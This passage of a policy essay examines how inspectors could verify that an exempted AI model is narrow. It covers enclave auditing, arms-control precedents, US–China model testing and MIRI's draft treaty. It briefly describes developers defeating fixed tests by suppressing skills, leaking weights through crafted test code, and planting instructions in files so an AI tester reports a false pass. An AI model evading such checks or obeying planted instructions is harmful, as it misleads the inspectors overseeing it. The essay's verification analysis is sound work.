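Fixed sets of questions work well in all these systems because both sides can approve the test once and then let it run. But a company that has suppressed a skill can defeat fixed questions most easily. The methods that caught Cedar and recovered biology knowledge that had supposedly been unlearned involved work on the weights.

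*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Pour Demain, a Brussels policy group, read a model's activations inside enclaves sold by the company Tinfoil. The group ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and used software from the UK AI Security Institute to copy out the activations as each layer ran. The enclave added about 33% to the running time.

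Much of that slowdown came from how the software works. A GPU normally records the instructions for producing a token and replays them, which saves a great deal of communication with the main processor. The software can't read activations during a replay, so it turns the recording off. The two processors then exchange more messages, and in an enclave each one has to be encrypted. In other timings from the same trial, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal use without an enclave, 1.567 seconds with activation reading, and 2.168 seconds with both activation reading and the enclave. The task therefore took nearly five times as long with both, though the enclave caused the smaller part of the delay. A tester running a few thousand short programs could easily tolerate that.

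Deciding what may leave the enclave is harder than paying for the time. Raw activations reveal the network's width, and a large enough collection might help a competitor copy the model. The tester could instead train the probe inside the enclave and take out only its accuracy, but then could not search the activations for anything unexpected and would learn little about why a probe had failed. Pour Demain's design also includes altering activations and calculating gradients, with controls on what data may leave, but the published timings cover only reading activations.

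None of these trials fine-tuned a model. In principle, an enclave suits fine-tuning well because it can run any program both sides have approved. The training code could be public, the examples would stay secret from the company, and the enclave would output only the scores before and after fine-tuning. Nobody would need to watch the company delete the retrained model, because it would be gone once the enclave shut down and its memory key disappeared.

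Size is one obstacle. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, while running a model takes about two. Training a protein model with 100 billion weights would need 1.6 terabytes, or at least 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The Gemini trial used one H100. Methods that train only a small number of added weights need much less memory, but a regulator would first have to establish that they recover hidden skills as well as full training does. Trask, Messing and colleagues name large clusters of enclaves as their next step. OpenMined's report on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could leak information about the model.

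The company would also have to read the training code carefully, because a dishonest tester could write a program that reports the number of layers instead of a score, or some of the weights a few digits at a time. Limiting the result to one rounded number per test would make leaking the weights very slow. A zero-knowledge version of the same test would need one of the slow proofs of training that Liu and Sharma mention.

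Open-ended testing fits this approach least well, because a good tester decides what to try next after seeing the last result. In the 2024 trial, preparing and approving a single computation took almost 27 minutes. At that rate, people from both organisations would have to meet for about 90 hours to run 200 follow-up tests. Trask, Messing and colleagues likewise found that by 2026 legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main bottleneck.

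The two sides could avoid most of these meetings by approving a general program once, for example one that passes any text to the model and returns the answer to the tester. AVERI received full answers in the Gemini trial, so the arrangement can deliver them. The tester could then question the model freely and in secret. The tester could also collect answers for distillation, so the company would probably ask for a limit on their number. A similar program could accept any set of fine-tuning examples up to an agreed size and return a score, which would let the tester try one excluded subject after another without further approval.

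Another approach is to run an AI agent inside the enclave in the tester's place. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an agent that reads a project's private code and answers an auditor's questions about it, with an attestation that ties the answers to the code. The drug company's tester could ask such an agent whether the training run began from random weights, or whether the dataset contained any source code, and ask follow-up questions without seeing the files. The agent currently relies on outside AI services, whose providers would also have to be trustworthy. The agent could also misjudge what it reads, since an attestation can show which agent read the files but not whether it overlooked a program disguised as a protein.

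## What rival states have let each other inspect

The companies and institutes in these trials volunteered and had little reason to expect each other to cheat. Arms control inspectors have often worked for governments that did expect cheating, so arms control treaties are a better guide to what a rival might allow.

### Counting covered warheads

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each side could make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, ten at bases with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (Type Two). Both sides used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

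For a Type One inspection, the host listed how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the host's crew exposed its front end, which held the reentry vehicles, each containing one warhead. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to protect their design, but inspectors had to be able to count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* adds that each reentry vehicle needed its own cover. If the host declared a covered object non-nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

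The inspectors learned almost nothing about a warhead's design, but they could determine how many warheads that missile carried. Under START I, the earlier treaty, inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum for its type. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes the count of actual warheads as a significant improvement.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If a country had overloaded a fifth of its 300 missiles, ten random picks would have found at least one about 90% of the time. If it had overloaded one in twenty, the chance would have been about 40%. The inspectors also had a database of declared weapons, updated every six months, and each missile, launcher and bomber carried its own identifier, so a single wrong count would have exposed a false declaration.

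The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty when they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never resumed. On 31 January 2023, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the State Department announced that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. Three weeks later, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. When Russia failed to provide its twice-yearly data by 30 March, the United States withheld its own, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The treaty expired in February 2026.

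A company could cover its network in a similar way. If a protein model outputs only amino acids, the company could show inspectors that the last layer has about 20 outputs and hide everything else about the layer. The way New START ended is a reason to give certificates an expiry date. A host that quarrels with the inspectors' government might shut the inspectors out at any time, and they would then not know what the company was training.

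### Managed access to chemical and nuclear sites

Inspectors can check missiles by counting them, but a chemical plant may contain thousands of legitimate secrets and perhaps one illegal process. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore allows managed access, in which the host can restrict what inspectors see as long as it still answers their question.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. Under the convention's verification annex, the host may protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, shrouding equipment and logging off computers. It may also have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals covered by the convention or their breakdown products. In return, the host must make every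 reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation.

The rule on samples would suit a program that searched the drug company's training data for source code and reported only whether it found any. The inspectors would still need to know that the program had searched the right dataset.

The timetable would suit AI inspections less well. A host may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. In the meantime, they can watch the exits and check vehicles, which helps prevent anyone from removing drums of nerve agent. But at one gigabyte a second, an engineer could copy the protein model's weights in under four minutes and then delete the original.

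By 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection of another. In the United States, a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate required, as a condition of ratification, that no sample taken in the country go to a foreign laboratory. A country that would not let a chemical sample leave for analysis would be very unlikely to let inspectors take home a copy of an AI model.

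Routine inspections of declared sites have a much better record. The treaty organisation's inspectors have made thousands, and in 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria had given up its declared stockpile years earlier, yet international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017. The inspectors could confirm what happened to the declared chemicals, but could not show that Syria had no others.

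The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes don't supply weapons, makes a claim much closer to a narrowness certificate. Its Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, is meant to give "credible assurance" that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors can visit many more places than under older agreements, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take environmental samples. A state can ask to limit what inspectors see, under an arrangement called managed access, to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build a bomb, but the limits must not prevent the agency from obtaining that assurance.

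Microscopic particles of uranium can stay on a wall or in a ventilation duct for years, which helps inspectors investigate past activity. In 2015, Iran agreed to let the agency investigate a building at Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected past work on nuclear weapons. Iranian technicians took swipe samples while the agency monitored them, and the agency's laboratories analysed the samples. The agency reported two particles of apparently processed uranium and concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. It also said that Iran's extensive alterations since 2012 had seriously undermined verification. Although Iran did the sampling, the inspectors still learned that its explanation was doubtful, but they couldn't establish exactly what had happened there.

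The International Atomic Energy Agency draws its broad conclusion about undeclared nuclear material only for states that have committed to purely peaceful nuclear programmes. The nuclear powers agreed to much less. The United States, for example, excluded activities of direct national security significance when it accepted the Additional Protocol. Iran and the United States would probably both have refused a rule that opened every military laboratory. A halt on AI training would face the same resistance if it required a navy to open its submarine-detection model to inspectors.

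### A warhead behind an information barrier

In the 1990s, Russia and the United States considered letting international inspectors monitor plutonium taken from dismantled weapons. The shapes and masses of the plutonium parts were still secret, and an ordinary radiation measurement would have revealed some of this information. In 1996, the two governments and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to monitor the plutonium without revealing these secrets.

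Their solution was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. The host puts the plutonium, in a closed container, next to the detectors. One instrument measures gamma rays to find the ratio of two forms of plutonium, which shows whether the material is weapons-grade. Another counts neutrons arriving close together to help estimate the mass. A computer inside the barrier compares these measurements with agreed thresholds, then turns on a green light if the container holds at least the agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium and a red light if it doesn't.

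Both sides had to trust the device. The host feared that it might store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors feared that it might show a green light whatever it measured. The usual remedy is to keep the electronics simple, design them jointly and build several identical copies. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and take another apart. They can also test the device on sources whose contents both sides know.

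American scientists demonstrated a system of this type to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in 2000. Two years later, the three parties ended the initiative, having largely solved the technical problems and nearly finished a draft legal agreement. Neither government signed the agreement, and no secret plutonium came under inspection. Rival states could therefore agree on a design, but it is unknown whether they would have relied on its results.

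Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not lawfully share weapon design information with it. The two countries could therefore work together only if the information barrier concealed everything secret. In 2009, they rehearsed dismantling an imaginary warhead in Norway, with a cobalt source in place of plutonium. The Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors. They also built a working information barrier together. A year later, they switched roles for an exercise on managed access at a British site.

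The exercises showed that inspectors from another country could follow an object through a secret facility using seals, cameras and yes-or-no measurements. They left open the difficult problem of how the inspectors could know that the object they started with was a real warhead. A host could put spare plutonium in a box, pass the measurements and keep the warhead.

Inspectors of AI models face the same problem, even in an enclave, because the drug company could submit a narrow model and keep a general one elsewhere. But they have an advantage over warhead inspectors, because a hash identifies one exact set of weights, while a simple information barrier can't distinguish two warheads of the same type. They could also use the training record to find out where the weights came from, which has no close counterpart for a warhead in a sealed container.

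### The biological weapons protocol

Biology is the least encouraging case. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. By 2001, the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages that would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories. Inspectors would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and could have investigated suspected violations. Host states would have had extensive rights to manage inspectors' access.

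In July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

These two objections are hard to satisfy together, since inspectors with more access would catch more violators but also see more secrets. The American government thought the draft did not strike an acceptable balance between them. A fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or anthrax, and its owner can clean it out before the inspectors arrive. A drug company may fear that a visitor could learn secrets from the equipment, the growth medium or the strain in the tank.

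Supporters of the protocol thought managed access could protect these secrets. Britain had run practice inspections at pharmaceutical sites in the 1990s and found that it could. American drug makers were unconvinced, and the US government had secrets of its own. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could have produced germs, to study the threat. Officials said these projects were defensive and legal, but a rival's inspectors might well have disagreed.

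Rivals had visited each other's biological sites before, without a protocol. In January 1991, American and British experts toured four laboratories of Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union described as civilian. Their hosts evaded questions and restricted what the visitors could examine, but the visitors saw an explosive test chamber and far more production capacity than vaccines required. They left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it the following year. Russian experts later visited American sites in return, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The exchange broke down in the mid-1990s over access to military sites.

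Of the four cases, biology most resembles the drug company's. The equipment has many legitimate uses, whether the work is permitted depends on what the owner does next, and an inspector may need to look where a commercial secret is kept. But nobody proposed an exemption in 2001. A company applying for one under a halt has a reason to cooperate that Mahley's government lacked, because it can't train if it refuses inspection.

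### Copying a file and looking at a warhead

An inspector could use a copy of the protein model's weights more easily than measurements of a warhead. Even a full set of measurements would help only a country that could obtain plutonium and spend years building the rest of the warhead, whereas running the copied model takes only suitable chips.

This difference affects the kind of cover a host can use. In each of the nuclear examples, inspectors could check a simple fact about objects at rest, such as how many there were or whether they contained plutonium. Testers of a narrow model need to find out what someone could make it do, so they have to run it and preferably retrain it. The host has to let them use the model while preventing them from taking it away, so it depends heavily on supervised machines and enclaves rather than a physical cover.

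Models are also easier to hide than missiles. The parties to New START could follow each missile by its identifier, because moving one takes a crew and a large vehicle. A company can make ten copies of a model in an afternoon, and deleting a file leaves no trace like the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors look for. Chips are harder to hide, so Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to track them from factory to data centre. They also argue that physical inspection can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready.

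Older methods of verification may also work for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence among those with clear precedents. An engineer who trained the protein model knows whether it started from a general language model, and can tell inspectors without handing over any weights. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, and a government could easily punish an engineer who talked.

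The same work notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption suits a narrowness certificate, because the applicant has to show that its model is narrow. A rival government would probably accept being refused a certificate more readily than being accused of cheating.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

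The United States has tested AI models from China, its main rival in AI, without a treaty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that also tests American models under voluntary agreements, has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

CAISI began by testing DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST, its parent agency. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities like those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older.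 GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

Two weeks later, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary test of Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), called ExploitBench, gives a model a known security flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate rested on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attacks. The agencies tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which outsiders can't do without the developers'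 help.

Moonshot later released the weights of K3 and, in November 2026, those of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) described the British institute's tests of the model on simulated networks. On three new networks, the Chinese model performed about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. Neither completed the hardest network. The institute pointed out that anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and that the developer cannot recall it.

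Published weights give a foreign agency white-box access without asking for consent. The developer never learns which tests the agency ran, so they can't leak to the host. The agency still needs enough hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 2.8 trillion weights. At about 16 bytes per weight, ordinary training would need 45 terabytes of memory, which would take at least 560 H100 chips to hold.

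The agency doesn't get the training data or the code, which limits what a tester can check about a model such as K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights. The company said this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. A foreign tester can download the model and check the 81%, but would need the unfiltered version to check the 90.5% and the training data to check what Moonshot removed. The tester could fine-tune the model on hacking examples and see how quickly it improved, but could not tell from the score alone whether Moonshot had filtered the data as it described.

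CAISI measured how capable these models were, which an evaluator can do with benchmarks. When the DeepSeek evaluation appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also put the results to political use, declaring that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese applicant would be reluctant to let an agency under Lutnick decide whether its model was narrow.

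A treaty could give every country white-box access by requiring the owners of exempted models to publish the weights. But the owners would lose their products, and any group with enough chips could try to turn a published model into a general one. For a model of dangerous proteins or submarine sounds, publication would be worse than a leak to one inspector.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese testers cannot examine the best American models in the same way, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights private. They also can't officially buy access to those models in China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't list China as a supported country, and OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by entities based in places like China.

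The distillation dispute shows that the restrictions don't keep everyone out. Chinese researchers have also published tests of American models. In late 2025, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, published risk ratings for about 50 models from China, the United States and Europe, including closed ones. Researchers can do this work with ordinary queries. But an official evaluator that bought access through a reseller would break the developer's terms, could lose the account mid-test, and could not be sure which model it was testing.

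Even with a reliable account, testers could only query the commercial version of a model with its filters on, which is too little access to rule out an ability. A Chinese agency can get white-box access to the open-weight models that American companies publish, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but these are weaker than the closed ones.

Renting hardware may not avoid the problem. A Chinese tester and an American developer could in principle run a joint test in an enclave on Nvidia chips in a third country. But in November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A joint test would probably need an exception to such restrictions.

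The present imbalance comes from commercial strategy and could change quickly. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, CAISI would be limited to queries too, as it largely was when it first tested K3. New START gave both sides the same inspection rights, and China seems unlikely to accept American inspectors in a closed laboratory unless it could send its own to San Francisco.

### Official talks in 2026

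The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI in 2026. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in New York in September, as part of trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

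Trump showed little interest in going further. On the morning of his summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that this was China's position too. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with a speech to the UN Security Council the day before, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments.

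The summit produced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence." Neither quoted passage mentions inspection or access to models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

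On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's account of the interview includes no agreement on testing. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

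No public record shows the US or China offering the other access to a closed model, its weights or its training data. The obstacles include distrust and competition for the lead. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. It also quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who argues that for an alert system the two sides need only recognise shared vulnerabilities, and don't have to establish strategic trust first.

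Exchanging testing methods would require similarly little of both sides. American and Chinese testers could draw programming exercises from public sources and agree on how many fine-tuning examples to use and what score counts as a fail. Each government could then test its own companies' models and publish results the other could interpret, but each would have to trust the other about which model it had tested.

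## What proposed AI agreements would let inspectors see

Neither government has published rules for inspecting the other's models, but researchers have drafted some. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has two versions of a draft treaty. One is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues at MIRI released the other in November 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. Both would ban the largest training runs and allow exemptions, but they would put different people in charge of inspections.

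### Exemptions by use

In the web version, *Article IV* bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP and further training of a finished model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. A new international agency can authorise exceptions if two thirds of the treaty's Executive Council vote for them. Exceptions can cover activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, as well as others that the agency's Director-General considers safe.

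These examples describe a model's intended use, not the abilities that a narrowness certificate describes. The drug company could argue that its protein model is medical technology, but the maker of a general chatbot that answers doctors' questions could argue the same about its chatbot. The article doesn't require an applicant to show that its model lacks other abilities, and it names no test or passing score. *Article II* defines 16 terms, including "training run" and "AI chips", but it doesn't define a narrow model.

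Scher and colleagues come closer in their proposed agreement's clause on research, which permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A certificate could use this wording, but someone would still have to turn it into a list of skills to test, a retraining budget and a maximum score.

The exemption matters a great deal to the applicant because *Article II* presumes that a developer who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The presumption means inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended, but it would also apply to the drug company if the company trained its protein model without an exemption.

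The company also needs its exemption before it trains the model, when there is nothing to query or fine-tune. At that point, the Council could consider only the planned data, the code and the network design. It would be sensible to grant the exemption provisionally, test checkpoints during training and confirm the exemption once the final model passes. The draft lets the agency pause a run if monitoring reveals "worrisome" abilities. But a protein model that had begun to write simple programs might not seem worrisome, even if it was no longer narrow.

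### Code, data and checkpoints

*Article IV* is much more specific about runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before such a run starts, the host state must report it to the agency and hand over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. It must also give agency staff supervised access to all the data, with a log of who opened what and protection against copying. The agency can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access to the data. It can also ask for other documents and demand checkpoints, including the final model.

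This access is nearly everything a tester would want for certification. With the checkpoints, the tester could replay parts of the training and fine-tune the final model. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, lets a notified body see a model's parameters only as a last resort.

The agency has 30 days to respond, after which its silence counts as approval. It can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, and states can appeal against excessive delays.

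However, these duties apply only to runs between the two limits, and the drug company's exempted run, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, is above both. For exempted runs of that size, the article requires only the agency's "oversight", which it does not define. Read literally, it would subject a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to a detailed inspection but might let one trained with 30 times as much compute avoid it, which the drafters can hardly have intended. Scher and colleagues' version closes this gap by applying the reporting duties to every run above 10^22 FLOP. In both versions, an exemption can also give runs between the limits a presumption of approval, so inspectors might look less closely at the models that someone has declared narrow.

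Under *Article XIII*, agency officials test finished models at the agency's own facilities or in monitored data centres. The agency chooses the methods, which could presumably include fine-tuning. Other states may learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results. They get no access to a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees.

The stated purpose of these tests is to show whether the treaty's computing limits need changing. In their notes on the same article, Scher and colleagues suggest checking whether models are becoming dangerous in particular domains and whether the training data prepares them for tasks such as automating AI research. Officials could use the same staff and equipment to test for narrowness, but the treaty would have to make an exemption depend on the result.

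The notes also give a reason for certificates to expire. Scher and colleagues want officials to keep up with new elicitation methods, because a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. A protein model that passed one year might therefore fail the next, even if its weights hadn't changed.

An agency that collected checkpoints from every large developer would be an attractive target for spies, who could steal many companies' models in one break-in. *Article IV* addresses this risk only by saying that the agency "will maintain robust security practices". Testing each model in a monitored data centre run by its developer would avoid gathering all the models in one place.

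### Retraining after the exemption

Both versions let anyone do training runs of less than 10^22 FLOP without oversight, and *Article II* counts fine-tuning as training. The drug company could therefore get its exemption, finish the protein model and then fine-tune it on source code, as long as it stayed under that limit.

For a model with 100 billion weights, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens, over 50 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attempt to restore a missing subject. The largest protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained needed 0.2% to 0.4% of their original training compute to recover what filtering had removed. For the drug company's model, 0.2% would be 6 × 10^21 FLOP, within the allowance. Learning to program from nothing might take more. But *Article II* doesn't say whether several runs in a row count as one, so the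 company might be able to continue training the following week.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, the most computing power an owner may keep outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. Their version also limits the memory of such a group of chips, to prevent training spread over many small sites. This limit would also hinder the drug company, because 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory and ordinary training of 100 billion weights needs about 1.6 terabytes. The company could still train only a small number of added weights, or do the fine-tuning openly in a monitored data centre, since a run of that size is allowed.

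The drafters set the lower limit at 10^22 FLOP because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. But those models were trained from scratch, and the same amount of computing can do much more with a model that has already had 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. An exemption should therefore require the owner to report all later training of the model, however small.

The tester's fine-tuning also counts as training. A test with 0.4% of the protein model's original training compute would use 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require a report. An exception for safety evaluations could cover the test if the Council had approved one.

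### Inspectors from both powers

The web version relies on an international agency. Scher and colleagues replace that agency with a technical body under an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would take part directly, because Scher and colleagues expect each country to want its own evidence about what the other is doing.

| Subject | Web version | Scher and colleagues' version |
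|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | Technical body decides; the US or China can veto |
| Approval of reported runs | Agency decides; silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Information about declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the US and China |
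| Auditors placed in high-risk organisations | From the agency | From the US and China |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Majority vote of the Council; agency officials inspect | Council must agree unanimously; inspectors need the approval of both the inspected and the requesting state |

Under Scher and colleagues' version, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to sign off before the drug company could start training. Each could refuse or demand changes. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. This check is meant to stop developers from using new methods that make training more powerful. It shows little about breadth, because a developer can build a protein model and a chatbot from the same approved parts. It could even count against a narrow model that needed an unusual layer to represent a protein's shape.

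The veto over exemptions could also become a bargaining tool. Whatever the tests had found, China could block an American drug company's exemption to hold back American industry, or approve it in return for an exemption of its own. A two-thirds vote prevents one state from doing this alone, but a group of states could still trade votes. States would have less to bargain over if the treaty set a test in advance and by default exempted any model that passed.

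Companies outside the United States and China would have the most to lose. The technical body must give both governments all the information it receives or generates that is relevant to compliance, without filtering it. If the drug company were French, American and Chinese inspectors could read its training code, but France would have no inspector of its own in an American laboratory unless it joined the Council. But Scher and colleagues' *Article XIII* says that states will not gain access to models they did not train. The draft doesn't explain how that fits with the duty to share all relevant information, or whether a checkpoint counts as information.

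Inspectors are not allowed to remove storage devices or data from the site. This protects the weights but not a training method that an expert can memorise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their plan would give up the American lead in AI. They accept both because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

Scher and colleagues' version is weaker on suspected secret sites than the one on the website. Under *Article X* of the web version, a majority of the Council can order an inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues keep the deadline but require consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The inspectors who approve training runs work only at declared sites, so they would not cover suspected secret ones.

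Both versions would also place auditors inside some organisations. The website's *Article IX* mentions projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research, a category that could well include a protein model of this size. An auditor based at the company could notice fine-tuning too small to require a report.

Scher and colleagues would treat military models differently, letting sensitive data centres rely more on automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. This might persuade a navy to allow some checking of its submarine-detection model, but inspectors would have to use automated equipment to establish what a visiting expert otherwise could. Scher and colleagues note that other states might think the arrangement unfair.

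### A data centre that both sides trust

Other researchers have looked for ways to answer inspectors' questions without showing them the underlying files. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both states trust not to leak. A developer would send its model and training records there, and software would repeat parts of the training, check the model's design or run tests. Only a short answer would leave the data centre. For the protein model, the answer might be that the records match the weights, the dataset contains no source code and the programming score is below the limit.

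Better security on the chips could create some of that trust. The data centre could also restrict how much information leaves it and employ resident staff with little outside contact. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing such a place would take one to six years and might require new chips. For four other methods, the upper end of their estimate was lower:

| Method | What the inspecting side learns | Estimated development time |
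|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the code | Most of what the code contains | 1–2 years |
| An enclave compares hashes of the model at training, testing and use | Whether it is the same model | 1–4 years |
| An AI system that both sides trust examines the files | The findings it has permission to report | 1–4 years |
| Added hardware monitors or restricts the chips | Whether the chips followed an agreed rule | 2–5 years |
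| A mutually trusted data centre reruns parts of the work | Whether the records are true, and answers to agreed questions | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart rated all five methods medium for feasibility. Reading code needs little new technology, but it is politically difficult because code and weights could become some of a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. A state that refuses to let foreigners read its code would have to wait for equipment that makes reading it unnecessary.

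For tests that use fine-tuning or activations, Scher and Thiergart see advantages in putting human inspectors inside the trusted data centre. Inspectors there can decide what to try next after each result, and enclaves are poorly suited to such open-ended testing. The data centre must then prevent whatever the inspectors learn from leaking out.

The AI tester would avoid that problem if both sides could build it together and trust it. It could fine-tune the protein model repeatedly, search the data and report only whether the model passed. It would also have to resist jailbreaks, because the applicant could plant instructions in the files for it to report a pass.

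### Six ways to check what the chips did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the developer trained the model as claimed and that the test results are genuine. They must also account for the rest of the computing in known data centres and establish that there are no hidden data centres. Testing the drug company's model would meet only some of these requirements.

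The authors propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on equipment:

- Security features inside the chips would record traces of what they did. These would provide the most detail, but both sides would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.
- Devices on the network cables would intercept the data that chips exchange and look for differences from the declared work. Owners could add them to existing chips, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips.
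- Sensors would measure things like power use to estimate how much computing took place, while a small, physically secured cluster repeated samples of the declared work. This could also work with existing chips but still poses unsolved technical problems.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. According to the paper, each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so a treaty that used several would survive the failure of one.

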